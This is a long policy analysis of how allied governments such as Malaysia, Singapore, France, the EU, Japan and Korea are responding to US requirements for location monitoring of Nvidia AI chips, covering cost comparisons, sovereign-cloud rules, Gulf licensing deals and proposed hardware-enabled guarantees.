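Most researchers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework, and PyTorch calls ready-made routines for jobs such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia has tuned these routines for each generation of its chips. Another company's chip needs its own versions, and if one is missing or slow, the whole model may run slowly or fail.

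Standard models are now fairly easy to move to other chips. AMD's tools convert much CUDA code automatically, and Rebellions supports the main open-source frameworks. ai& in Tokyo already uses common open-source software, so 권 reports that the first Rebellions system is expected to be able to start work on the day it arrives. That is a sales promise, but a plausible one for running popular models.

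Training is harder, because a run can depend on thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, and an error that appears once a day on each chip would appear thousands of times a day across the cluster. Research groups and hospitals also have old programs written directly in CUDA, perhaps by a student who left years ago. AI models can now do much of the rewriting for a new chip, which should make switching cheaper, but somebody still has to check that a program for reading scans gives the same answers as before.

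Lock-in is therefore weakest for running a few standard models and strongest for a public cluster that promises to support whatever its researchers bring.

### A quarter of a 10,000-GPU cluster

Suppose a European country plans a public cluster of 10,000 Nvidia B200s for its universities, hospitals and ministries. A minister suggests spending a quarter of the hardware budget on a non-American inference chip instead. The assumptions below are illustrative, since few buyers publish what they paid.

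- Each B200 costs $50,000 with its share of the servers and network, so 10,000 cost $500 million.
- A dollar spent on the other chip buys 60% as much useful work.
- The other chips start work nine months after Nvidia's.
- Forty engineers, at $250,000 a year each, spend two years adapting and testing software, which costs $20 million.
- The cluster closes after five years. Electricity and the building cost the same in every case.

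If all the chips are Nvidia's, the cluster does 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 B200-years of work, where a B200-year is the work one B200 does in a year.

Under the minister's plan, 7,500 B200s provide 37,500 B200-years of computing over five years. The other $125 million buys the equivalent of 1,500 B200s, which run for 4.25 years and add about 6,400 B200-years. The total is about 43,900 B200-years, or 12% less, and the software makes the cluster cost 4% more.

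The country could also buy enough of the other chips to make up for their lower performance. It would then need to spend $208 million on them instead of $125 million.

| Plan | Hardware and software cost | Work over five years (B200-years) | Work compared with all Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia | $500 million | 50,000 | – |
| 5% of the hardware budget on the other chip | $520 million | 48,800 | 2% less |
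| 25% of the hardware budget on the other chip | $520 million | 43,900 | 12% less |
| 25%, plus extra chips to match the performance | $603 million | 48,100 | 4% less |

The result depends most on the assumption that the other chip does 60% as much work per dollar. If it did 90% as much, the minister's plan would lose 6% of the cluster's output, and if it did 30% as much, the plan would lose 19%.

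Software costs make a small purchase look expensive. A ministry that wanted 5% of the cluster on another chip would spend $25 million on hardware and nearly as much on software engineers. Several allies could share most of the software work, which is a good reason to choose the same second supplier.

The averages understate the slowdown for the largest training runs, because it is hard to spread one run across two kinds of chip. A run that took 60 days on all 10,000 B200s would take about 80 days if it could use only 7,500.

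Supply may be an even bigger problem than cost. Matching the peak arithmetic speed of 2,500 B200s would take about 22,000 of FuriosaAI's RNGD chips, more than the company expects to make in 2026 and over half of what it plans for 2027. Matching their memory speed, which often matters more when a model is answering users, would take about 13,000. Even then, one medium-sized public cluster would use about a third of the production planned for 2027, so the assumed nine-month delay could be optimistic.

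### What a second supplier is good for

The strongest reason to buy other chips is to protect a small amount of sensitive work. A defence or health ministry could run its most confidential models on a few hundred Korean chips in its own building, with no Nvidia software reporting on them. A ministry usually runs a few known models, so the software problem is manageable, and it can tolerate slower chips more easily than a neocloud can.

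A second supplier also gives a country some bargaining power, mostly over Nvidia. If it has already moved a tenth of its work to AMD, it can credibly refuse to send Nvidia its telemetry. But moving $125 million of orders would barely hurt a company that had $57 billion in revenue in the three months to October 2025, and while chips are scarce Nvidia can sell them to someone else. Allies would have to buy together to make much difference. None of this would put much pressure on BIS, which would care far more about a concession on chipmaking equipment.

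Nobody in the allied countries can replace American AI chips soon. If FuriosaAI doubled its output every year, it would make 320,000 RNGD chips in 2030. Their combined peak speed would equal that of about 36,000 B200s, or roughly that of the Huawei chips DeepSeek plans to put in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Later Korean chips will be faster, but so will Nvidia's. An ally that wants to train large models in the next five years will almost certainly use American chips, whatever monitoring comes with them.

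## What have allied governments chosen to do?

No allied government appears to have publicly accepted or rejected Fleet Intelligence or the location checks in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia announced its requirement only on November 30, 2026, so ministries have had little time to respond. But the bill has been public since May 2025, and most of the discussion since then about what allies fear has come from American trade groups, campaigners and think tanks.

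Allied ministers have said a lot about related subjects, such as export licences, foreign access to data and the supply of chips. Their actions on these subjects are the best available guide to how they might treat monitoring, but an imperfect one, because a government can resent export licences without objecting to monitoring. Some governments may also have objected in private, since a government waiting for an American licence has good reason not to complain in public.

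### Accept, bargain, hedge or replace

A government that learns its chips will report to a foreign company has roughly four choices, and it can combine them.

- It can accept the monitoring. This is reasonable if it wants the chips more than it minds the reports, or if it wants to catch smugglers too.
- It can bargain, agreeing to some conditions and refusing others. To do this it needs something that Washington or Nvidia wants.
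- It can hedge by buying American chips for most purposes and keeping sensitive work on protected systems, such as a locally controlled cloud or machines with no outside connection. It then pays for extra protection on only part of its computing.
- It can replace the supplier. This costs the most, and for training large models there is not yet an allied chip to switch to.

Southeast Asian governments have mostly accepted American controls and bargained over the details. European governments have mostly hedged.

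### Malaysia wants its own count

Malaysia had controls on these chips before the November rule. Since July 2025, exporting American AI chips from Malaysia or shipping them through it has required a Malaysian permit. The government introduced the controls under pressure from Washington, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters report.

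On November 12, 2026, a few days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres, including their use of advanced chips. Companies planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in.

This is the closest any of these governments has come to a public position on chip monitoring, and it supports monitoring if Malaysia does it. The law would give Malaysian officials some of the information in Nvidia's inventory that they do not automatically receive. But a declaration made when the chips arrive does not show where they are a year later, so Malaysia would still need inspections, or something like a ping, to find out.

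Within a week, Johari changed his position on Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips. On November 12 he said he had no plans to investigate its Malaysian unit, because he could not see what law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres. The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left Malaysia (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). By November 18 Malaysia was investigating the unit (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

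A Malaysian deputy minister said on November 19 that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Five days later, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that officials had advised data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies, including Megaspeed.

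Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, puts data centre and cloud investment at RM123.5 billion, or roughly $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, and warns that projects that rely on Chinese demand for AI may be at risk. Johari told operators to comply with the American rules and promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington had explained them.

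He also complained that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips illegally, and said "we cannot simply accuse". A reliable location record would provide some of that evidence if the Americans shared it.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has bargained more openly, but over chips that American companies make in Malaysia, not the ones that Malaysian data centres buy. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he told parliament on December 1 that he would accept an American condition that the American companies' chips go only to the United States. He would not accept one that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

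Anwar said he had put this position to President Trump in Manila, and to Rubio and the US trade representative. He conceded that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its chip and electronics industries. For the same reason, he would probably also accept location checks on Nvidia's chips, as long as they did not force him to turn away Chinese companies.

Malaysian politicians mostly mean data when they talk about sovereignty. *Ahli Parlimen gesa kukuh kedaulatan data susulan risiko keselamatan* (Chung, 2026), a Malay-language report, describes how one government MP and one opposition MP both asked where AI users' data ends up. *Digital sovereignty* (Dzulqarnain, 2026) covers a directive to develop government digital services internally, which the government justified by data security. Neither source discusses the information a chip sends to its maker.

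### Singapore asks for "trusted access"

The two Singaporean ministries responsible for the issue said in a joint statement that they were studying the November rule and talking to American officials and affected companies (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). They noted the exemption for American-owned companies (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026) but did not publicly object to it.

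A government spokesperson called Singapore "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their link with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said Singapore would work to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses, according to Ng (2026), in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*.

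Singapore is therefore asking Washington to trust it, and has not challenged Washington's right to decide whom to trust. This approach suits a country that has little hardware to bargain with and whose economy depends on foreign companies trusting the contracts and customs forms filed there. Teo also spoke of helping OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind expand in Singapore, which would be harder during a quarrel over chips.

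Singapore and the United States have disagreed over the investigations. Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its own inquiries despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server maker Supermicro. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the two governments have since agreed to keep communication open.

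Singapore prosecutes suspected chip smugglers under its own law rather than enforcing other countries' unilateral export rules directly. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. Because the alleged offence is a lie told in Singapore, a Singaporean court can try the case without applying American export law.

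Thailand, a treaty ally of the United States, was the least troubled. Ang quotes its vice minister for commerce as saying that Thailand did not want to be a hub for shipping these goods on to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks with the GPUs missing.

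### SecNumCloud

The best-known hedge is France's SecNumCloud, a security certificate for cloud services. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, introduced it in 2016 and added protection against foreign law in 2022. A certified provider must have its headquarters in the EU and keep customers' data there. No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24% of the company, and non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. Since 2024, French law has broadly required state bodies to use this kind of protection when they put particularly sensitive data on a commercial cloud.

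The shareholding limits are meant to keep the provider out of reach of American legal demands under the CLOUD Act and similar laws, but the provider can still use American technology. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, received the certificate in December 2025 for a cloud that runs on Google's software.

SecNumCloud does not restrict who designs the processors, so a certified cloud can run on Nvidia GPUs. But it requires certified providers to keep technical data about their infrastructure, such as system logs, inside the EU, which could conflict with chip monitoring. If a certified French neocloud had to send a minute-by-minute record of its machines to an Nvidia service outside the EU, it might have to choose between its certificate and its chip supplier. ANSSI has not publicly ruled on this, and the neocloud might avoid the conflict by sending only the inventory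 or by using a server in Europe.

### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed something similar for the whole EU, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). It is still a draft, and the European Parliament and the member governments have to agree on it. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for its members, the proposal is meant to address the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign companies for cloud and AI services.

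The main tool is a set of four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. In its legal analysis *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects these levels to be one of the main political fights over the law. The table combines Grosswald's description of the levels in *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* with Irion's legal analysis in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026).

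| Level | Main requirement | Could an American cloud company take part? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from countries outside the EU | Yes, through some "sovereign cloud" arrangements |
| 3 | European ownership, control and staff | Generally no, unless the Commission recognises its home country as an "associated" one |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | No |

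According to Irion, about 70% of public-sector activities would need only level 1. A public body could ask for a higher level only if the work contributed to "the preservation of public order". A town library's booking system would almost certainly stay at level 1, while a police database would probably qualify for a higher level. Irion concludes that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it.

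Grosswald and Irion disagree about chips. Grosswald describes the top tier, which includes defence and covers roughly 1% of public procurement, as effectively requiring hardware and software made in the EU. Irion finds that the draft expressly excludes hardware from the sovereignty assessment, and recommends adding it. Irion's account is more convincing because it closely examines the relevant part of the draft. Europe also lacks advanced chip factories, so the rule Grosswald describes would leave its armies with almost no eligible hardware to buy.

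The draft does reward European hardware slightly. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* describes a criterion called "European added value" for bids to supply innovative cloud services and AI systems. It would be worth 15 points out of 120, and bidders could earn points by using hardware or software designed or made in the EU. A bid built on Nvidia chips could still earn some of the 15 with European software. Even if it earned none, it would win if it scored more than 15 points higher on price and quality, which would not be difficult at present.

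The Commission dealt with chips mainly in the Chips Act 2.0, part of the same round of measures (Hale, 2026, *EU reveals new plans to cut reliance on US and Chinese tech*). That proposal is industrial policy and would not affect what information an imported chip reports.

Like Malaysia, the EU wants to gather data on computing resources. *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, mentions EU-level monitoring of computing capacity and demand. The monitoring is meant to help plan data centres, not to catch smugglers, but European officials evidently think the information is worth having.

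### Rubio's cable of November 23

The State Department regards these European rules as trade barriers. In a cable on November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act and oppose procurement rules that exclude American companies. EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law*, which carries a Reuters report on the cable, gives December 19 as the deadline for diplomats to raise the issue with their counterparts.

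Rubio complained that foreign governments were citing the CLOUD Act to justify policies that "disadvantage or exclude" American providers. In Europe, he said, SecNumCloud and the EU's draft act kept American companies out of sensitive work. He also cited debates in Malaysia as a sign that the concern was spreading beyond Europe. He told diplomats to point out that the Justice Department oversees requests for foreign data, that companies can challenge them in court, and that many other countries have similar laws. He also told them to distinguish the CLOUD Act from China's rules, which he said allow no effective appeal.

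A French official replied that SecNumCloud was meant to guarantee that nobody could seize European data outside a European legal framework. The Commission said its act struck "the right balance" between sovereignty and openness to like-minded partners.

Rubio has a point about the effect of SecNumCloud, since an American company cannot get the certificate for a cloud it owns, however good its security is. But "exclude" is too strong, because Google earns money from the cloud that S3NS runs. The procedural safeguards he cites also don't address the French objection. A French ministry that wants only French or European courts to decide who may see its files gains little from an American judge's careful review of the request.

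The Reuters account of the cable does not mention Fleet Intelligence, location checks or any other monitoring of chips. If American embassies had been reporting that allies were angry about chip tracking, a cable on foreign distrust of American technology would have been a natural place to respond to those allies. The omission doesn't prove that allies weren't angry, because the cable was about one law and went out a week before Nvidia's announcement.

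### National computing programmes

Other allies have made large decisions about whose chips to buy, and their stated reasons are mostly economic.

Japan first approached the issue as one of economic security, and in 2022 it added cloud services to its list of critical supplies, alongside items such as antibiotics and semiconductors. In 2024 it offered up to ¥72.5 billion to five Japanese companies to expand their AI computing, with Sakura Internet receiving most of the money. The resulting data centres are under Japanese ownership and jurisdiction, but Japan still depends on Nvidia because the companies bought its chips.

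Japan made a more telling decision in August 2025, when the research institute Riken announced that the successor to Fugaku, the country's leading supercomputer, would combine processors from the Japanese company Fujitsu with Nvidia's GPUs. Fugaku itself runs on Fujitsu processors and has no GPUs. Riken went ahead even though the Chip Security Act had been public for three months and China had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors a few weeks earlier.

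South Korea made an even larger commitment that October, when Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs, including up to 50,000 for government projects. The government also wants Korean chips, and it originally required its planned National AI Computing Center to use them for half of its capacity by 2030. This requirement was industrial policy, meant to create customers for companies such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions. After two tenders attracted no bidders, the government dropped the requirement and other terms that companies disliked, and a consortium led by Samsung SDS then bid.

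Britain has mixed its chip suppliers somewhat. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the country's most powerful public AI computer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million for a Cambridge supercomputer with AMD chips. It has also promised to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for British AI hardware. Officials presented these decisions as ways to give researchers more computing power and help British companies grow.

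In December 2024, Canada set aside C$2 billion for what it calls sovereign computing, citing researchers' access to affordable capacity and the protection of Canadian data. One of the first awards, worth up to C$240 million, helped the Canadian AI company Cohere buy computing power from a new data centre in Ontario. The American cloud company CoreWeave was to run the data centre with Nvidia's chips, so the data would be in Canada but on machines held by an American company.

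India, a partner rather than a formal ally, has focused most on price. Under its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, the government subsidises time on about 38,000 chips in private data centres. Most are Nvidia's, and some are from other American designers. Start-ups and universities can rent a chip for around ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour.

None of these five governments gave foreign monitoring of chips as a reason. That does not mean they consented to the monitoring, since they ordered most of this hardware before Fleet Intelligence was compulsory for anyone.

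### Do armed forces treat American chips differently?

Allied armed forces buy much the same American technology as civilian users, but isolate it from outside networks. In 2025 the German armed forces' IT company and Britain's Ministry of Defence signed contracts for Google's "air-gapped" cloud, which runs in the customer's own data centre with no link to the internet or to Google. NATO's communications agency ordered the same product that November. Singapore's defence ministry chose an isolated cloud from Oracle.

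France, which is stricter than most about foreign suppliers, made a similar choice. For Asgard, its armed forces' classified AI supercomputer, it chose a bid from France's Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise over one from the French computer maker Atos. According to French press reports, the machine uses Nvidia GPUs. The armed forces ministry said that it would have no internet connection and that only French citizens with security clearance would maintain it.

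Isolating classified computers is the purest form of hedging, but chip monitoring did not cause it. Armed forces isolated these machines long before anyone proposed pinging GPUs, because they were worried about hackers and leaks. Isolation also blocks telemetry and pings. Nvidia's current requirement does not affect these machines because it applies to neoclouds. The Chip Security Act could affect them, though perhaps only through audits.

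A disconnected machine still needs spare parts and eventually a replacement, and isolating it does not protect the supply of either. The French army depends on American companies for both as much as a hospital does.

### How much does monitoring explain?

Governments in the table have often combined choices, so the third column gives only the closest match. "Accept" means that a government went along with American chips and controls, whether or not it agreed to location checks.

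| Government | Decision | Closest choice | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Told data centres to comply with US rules; may keep its own count of chips | Accept and bargain | Investment and preventing illegal trade |
| Singapore | Seeks "trusted access" | Accept and bargain | Reputation and business access to chips |
| France | SecNumCloud for sensitive public data | Hedge | Foreign legal demands for data |
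| EU | Draft rules for public bodies' cloud services | Hedge | Too little capacity and dependence on foreign providers |
| Japan | Subsidies for domestic clouds; Nvidia GPUs in its next flagship supercomputer | Hedge on ownership, accept the chips | Economic security |
| South Korea | Large Nvidia order, with support for Korean chips | Accept now, replace some later | Industrial policy |
| Britain | Nvidia and AMD supercomputers, with support for British hardware | Accept now, replace some later | Research capacity and industrial policy |
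| Canada | Public money for computing on Canadian soil | Hedge | Affordable access and control of data |
| India | Subsidised time on private companies' chips | Accept | Price |

Chip monitoring explains very little of this. France and Japan settled their basic approach in 2022, and India and Canada announced their programmes in 2024, all before the Chip Security Act existed, so it cannot have driven those choices. After the bill appeared, Japan and South Korea moved closer to Nvidia, the opposite of what TechNet and the other trade groups would have predicted, although neither government yet knew whether the bill would pass.

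Fear of a cut-off has had more influence, particularly in Europe, but people tend to exaggerate that influence too. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its best models worldwide because of an American order. The Commission had published the EU's draft act nine days earlier, so the suspension cannot have prompted the draft, though it may affect how the Parliament votes on it.

Europe's longest-standing worry is legal access to data, and the remedy for it is to change cloud providers. EUalive reports that the Dutch government and a Danish rail operator have made moves similar to the Commission's sovereign-cloud contracts, as public bodies increasingly ask for operational control, their own encryption keys and a way to leave a provider. A cloud service could meet all three demands even if its Nvidia chips reported their location every hour.

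Malaysia and Singapore were responding to licences and a smuggling scandal. They had more reason than most countries to object to American supervision, but neither publicly objected to checks on where the chips were. Malaysia asked the United States for better evidence and began drafting plans to collect its own.

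## On what terms could allies accept monitoring?

A government that wants "trusted access" to American chips, as Singapore's does, has good reason to welcome location checks because they could make Washington more willing to sell.

### Access in return for verification

Supporters of the Chip Security Act point to how little BIS can currently see. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, a commentary by Kit Conklin, notes that one export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and that American inspections have historically reached less than 1% of goods. An official deciding whether a Malaysian company may have 5,000 chips must therefore rely mostly on paperwork. Approving the sale risks losing the chips to China, and refusing it may turn away an honest customer. The CAIS Action Fund calls this an "impossible choice" and argues that location checks would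 remove it.

Conklin calls the result "trusted trade". Burga made the same case in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, saying that the United States could ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries. Conklin has an interest in the outcome because he works for Exiger, which sells software for monitoring supply chains.

The argument is strongest where the US restricts chip sales because it fears smuggling. That is BIS's stated reason for requiring licences for sales to Singapore and Malaysia. German and Japanese companies can already make ordinary purchases without a licence, so a location check would gain them nothing now, though it might give them some protection against a future licence requirement.

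Location checks also do little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips, so Conklin wants BIS to look as well at who owns a data centre and who can use its chips through the cloud. A buyer that hoped to get a licence by accepting location checks alone might then face these checks too.

Nobody has promised the buyer anything in return for accepting monitoring, either. When Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, he said security measures would let the United States "continue to expand access", according to MeriTalk. But the June 2026 text before the U.S. House of Representatives does not guarantee any buyer more chips.

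### What the Gulf states received

Chip sales to the Gulf are the closest thing to a test of what terms allies would accept. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the condition vague and urged the department to publish the details.

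G42's press release, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* (AAP), linked the licence to a "common operating picture" developed with the Americans. G42 later said this would give US officials continuous information about where the chips were, who physically controlled them and whether their use was authorised. G42 also intends to track the chips' work down to individual tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

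In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured group of countries. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) reports that the Emirati government, approved companies including G42, and American companies there such as Amazon and xAI no longer need licences for AI chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that this access is limited to approved entities. The exemptions appear to have survived the November rule, because it restored older licence requirements for a group of countries that the Emirates had left in July.

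A country whose leading AI company promised intensive monitoring thus got much easier licensing within eight months, but the order of events weakens this as evidence. G42 announced that it intended to build the tracking system after the Emirates had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, in January 2026. The first licences had come two months before that. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* still describes the system as a pilot. G42 seems to have got its first chips partly for a promise of monitoring, since BIS had no long record of monitored chips to judge.

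The law firm Baker McKenzie lists other reasons BIS had: the Emirates' defence partnership with the United States, its help during the 2026 strikes on Iran, its commitment to effective export controls and its commercial ties. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* adds that BIS cited an American export control officer based in the Emirates and joint monitoring of sensitive trade. This older kind of verification probably helped. But the Emirates had also committed $1.4 trillion to the partnership, according to the embassy, and few allies could match that.

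There is no public case of a country or customer getting easier licensing simply because its chips had passed location checks.

The Gulf example should also worry an ally that wants to share only its chips' location, because G42's system tracks tokens and so monitors the chips' activity. G42 offers the system as a "replicable blueprint" for other Pax Silica countries, which include Japan, South Korea, Britain, the Netherlands and Singapore. If one of Washington's favoured customers volunteers for activity monitoring, a customer that shares only location could look uncooperative.

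### Do the licences for Singapore and Malaysia count against the argument?

Singapore belongs to Pax Silica too, and it prosecutes suspected chip smugglers. BIS still imposed licence requirements on it in November 2026, so cooperation alone does not guarantee access.

This is not a fair test of location checks, however, because Nvidia announced its monitoring requirement eleven days after the licences took effect. Supporters could even say that, as they had predicted, BIS restricted both honest buyers and smugglers because it couldn't tell them apart.

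Under the exemption for American-owned companies, exporters report sales to BIS instead of obtaining a licence. BIS gets information in return for allowing access, an arrangement it has offered to owners it already trusts. Singapore could reasonably ask for the same terms for local companies whose chips pass regular checks.

Monitoring might also protect a government from blame. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. Malaysia could use its own reliable location records to answer such an accusation or act on it.

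### Limiting what the checks reveal

An ally that sees some benefit in monitoring can still bargain over how it works. The least intrusive version gives only a yes-or-no answer about the region. In the Johor example, the operator of the landmark server in Singapore could set it to return "yes" for any valid reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds. Such a reply means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server, well outside China, and the server could delete the exact time at once. The operator should pass on only the failures, because a full list of "yes" answers would still show how many chips the country has.

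The choice of operator also matters. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run both the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would then not hold the location records, and BIS would not routinely see them. But BIS could decertify an operator that displeased it, and American courts could compel one that did business in the United States. An ally could ask to certify the operator jointly with BIS. Avellar notes that no system yet exists for accrediting even third-party auditors, so there would be time to negotiate.

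An ally could also run the landmark servers itself. Malaysia, which is considering its own count of chips, would then hold the records under Malaysian law and could refuse to collect anything beyond location. But Washington would have to trust Malaysia's timing, because whoever runs a server controls its clock. A corrupt official could not forge a chip's signature but could record a 30-millisecond reply as taking 2 milliseconds, which would make a distant chip appear close to the server. If each government ran a server in the same city, each could trust its own clock, but Washington would again have the records.

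Spot checks might suit both sides better. Malaysia would keep the full register, and BIS would pick serial numbers at random from Nvidia's sales records, which it can already obtain. Malaysia would then have to show that those particular chips were present, with an American official watching. If a fraction *m* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one missing chip is about

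1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips were missing, 60 checks would detect the loss 95% of the time. If only 1% were missing, 60 checks would detect it 45% of the time, and BIS would need about 300 to reach 95%. A smuggler who took ten chips would probably go undetected, but ten chips would make little difference to Chinese AI. BIS would learn whether large numbers were missing without receiving a live inventory.

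Publishing the chip's firmware would let an ally's engineers search it for hidden functions, such as a shut-off command, and see what each update changed. They would also need proof that the chip was running the published version, and that proof would come from circuits the chip's manufacturer had built. Open firmware would not protect data after it leaves the chip.

### Legal limits, and the SWIFT precedent

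Allies could ask for a treaty or other written agreement that limits the use of monitoring records to anti-smuggling work, bans sharing them with intelligence agencies and requires operators to delete records of passed checks after, say, 30 days.

The EU has negotiated terms for American monitoring before. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly subpoenaed records of international payments from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. Newspapers revealed this in 2006. SWIFT then stopped storing its European messages in the United States, which put them beyond the Treasury's direct reach, so Washington had to negotiate with the EU for access. Under their 2010 agreement, the Treasury may search the data only to fight terrorism and must delete unextracted records within five years. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request for data, and overseers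 appointed by the EU can block searches.

The agreement has worked imperfectly. Europol's data-protection supervisors complained in 2011 that the American requests were too vague to check properly. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had been getting into SWIFT's network by other means. The written limits restrained the Treasury, which had agreed to them, more than they could restrain a spy agency. The EU got those limits only once it had something to withhold, and an ally that already hosts the landmark servers would be in a similar position.

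An ally could seek an exemption for military sites. This would protect its most sensitive chips but not those in hospitals or neoclouds, and a smuggler might pose as a defence contractor. The June 2026 text contains no such exemption, but the Commerce Secretary might trust an allied defence ministry to count its own chips and sign for them.

The table shows how far each arrangement would answer four of the allies' worries.

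| Arrangement | American spying | Theft of the records | Later demands for more data | Hidden shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer about region | Partly | Partly | Partly, as a ping collects little else | No |
| Certified third party | Partly, if outside US jurisdiction | No | A little | No |
| Host country holds the records | Mostly | No, the thief has a new target | Mostly | No |
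| Open firmware | No | No | Partly, as changes are visible | Partly |
| Legal limits on use and retention | Partly | Partly, as there is less to steal | Partly, until someone changes the law | No |
| Military exemption | At those sites | At those sites | At those sites | No |

### Could a chip enforce the agreement itself?

None of these arrangements fully addresses the fear of a hidden shut-off, and most of them depend on people keeping promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores a design that would use hardware to enforce some of these promises. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the work.

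A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a second, secure processor to the AI chip. It would work roughly like this:

1. The parties agree on a set of rules, which all of them can inspect.
2. The secure processor, called the guarantee processor, checks the AI chip's activity against those rules.
3. It signs a statement that the chip has complied, or blocks an operation that the rules forbid.
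4. A protective enclosure surrounds both processors, and the device disables itself if someone tampers with it.
5. The rules change only when the agreed parties approve an update.

An ally could insist on a rule that its chips answer one location check a day and report nothing else. Washington could not add telemetry later without the ally's approval. That requirement would be a stronger barrier to expanded monitoring than an act of Congress, which a later Congress can repeal.

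But to get protection against remote control, an ally would have to accept hardware that could itself be used for remote control. A processor that can block forbidden operations can also block permitted ones if somebody subverts it. Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in the part that handles operating licences could let one bloc restrict another's chips.

FlexHEGs are still a proposal, and the Nvidia chips now in allied data centres do not have them. Aarne and Petrie expected the first versions to be improvised from existing security parts and unsuitable for long-term international use. Commercial designers rush to release new chips and usually plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state. Open-source security projects such as OpenTitan could provide a better starting point, but the tamper-proof enclosure would probably need new research.

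### Why it is hard to trust the hardware

Even a published design can hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards that people suspected the NSA of weakening. One, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, very probably contained a backdoor, and the US standards agency withdrew it in 2014. The other was DES. Much of the suspicion about it in the 1970s came from unexplained design choices, which turned out to strengthen the cipher against an attack that outside researchers did not publish until about 1990. Experts could read both designs in full and still argued about them for years.

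The buyer of a chip also has to know that the factory built what the design shows. Inspectors can image a finished chip in great detail, but they cannot do this to every chip. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. By the same formula, the chance falls to about 10% for a batch of 100, which could be enough for a spy agency to target one ministry. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest assigning chips to customers at random, so that nobody can steer the compromised ones to a chosen target.

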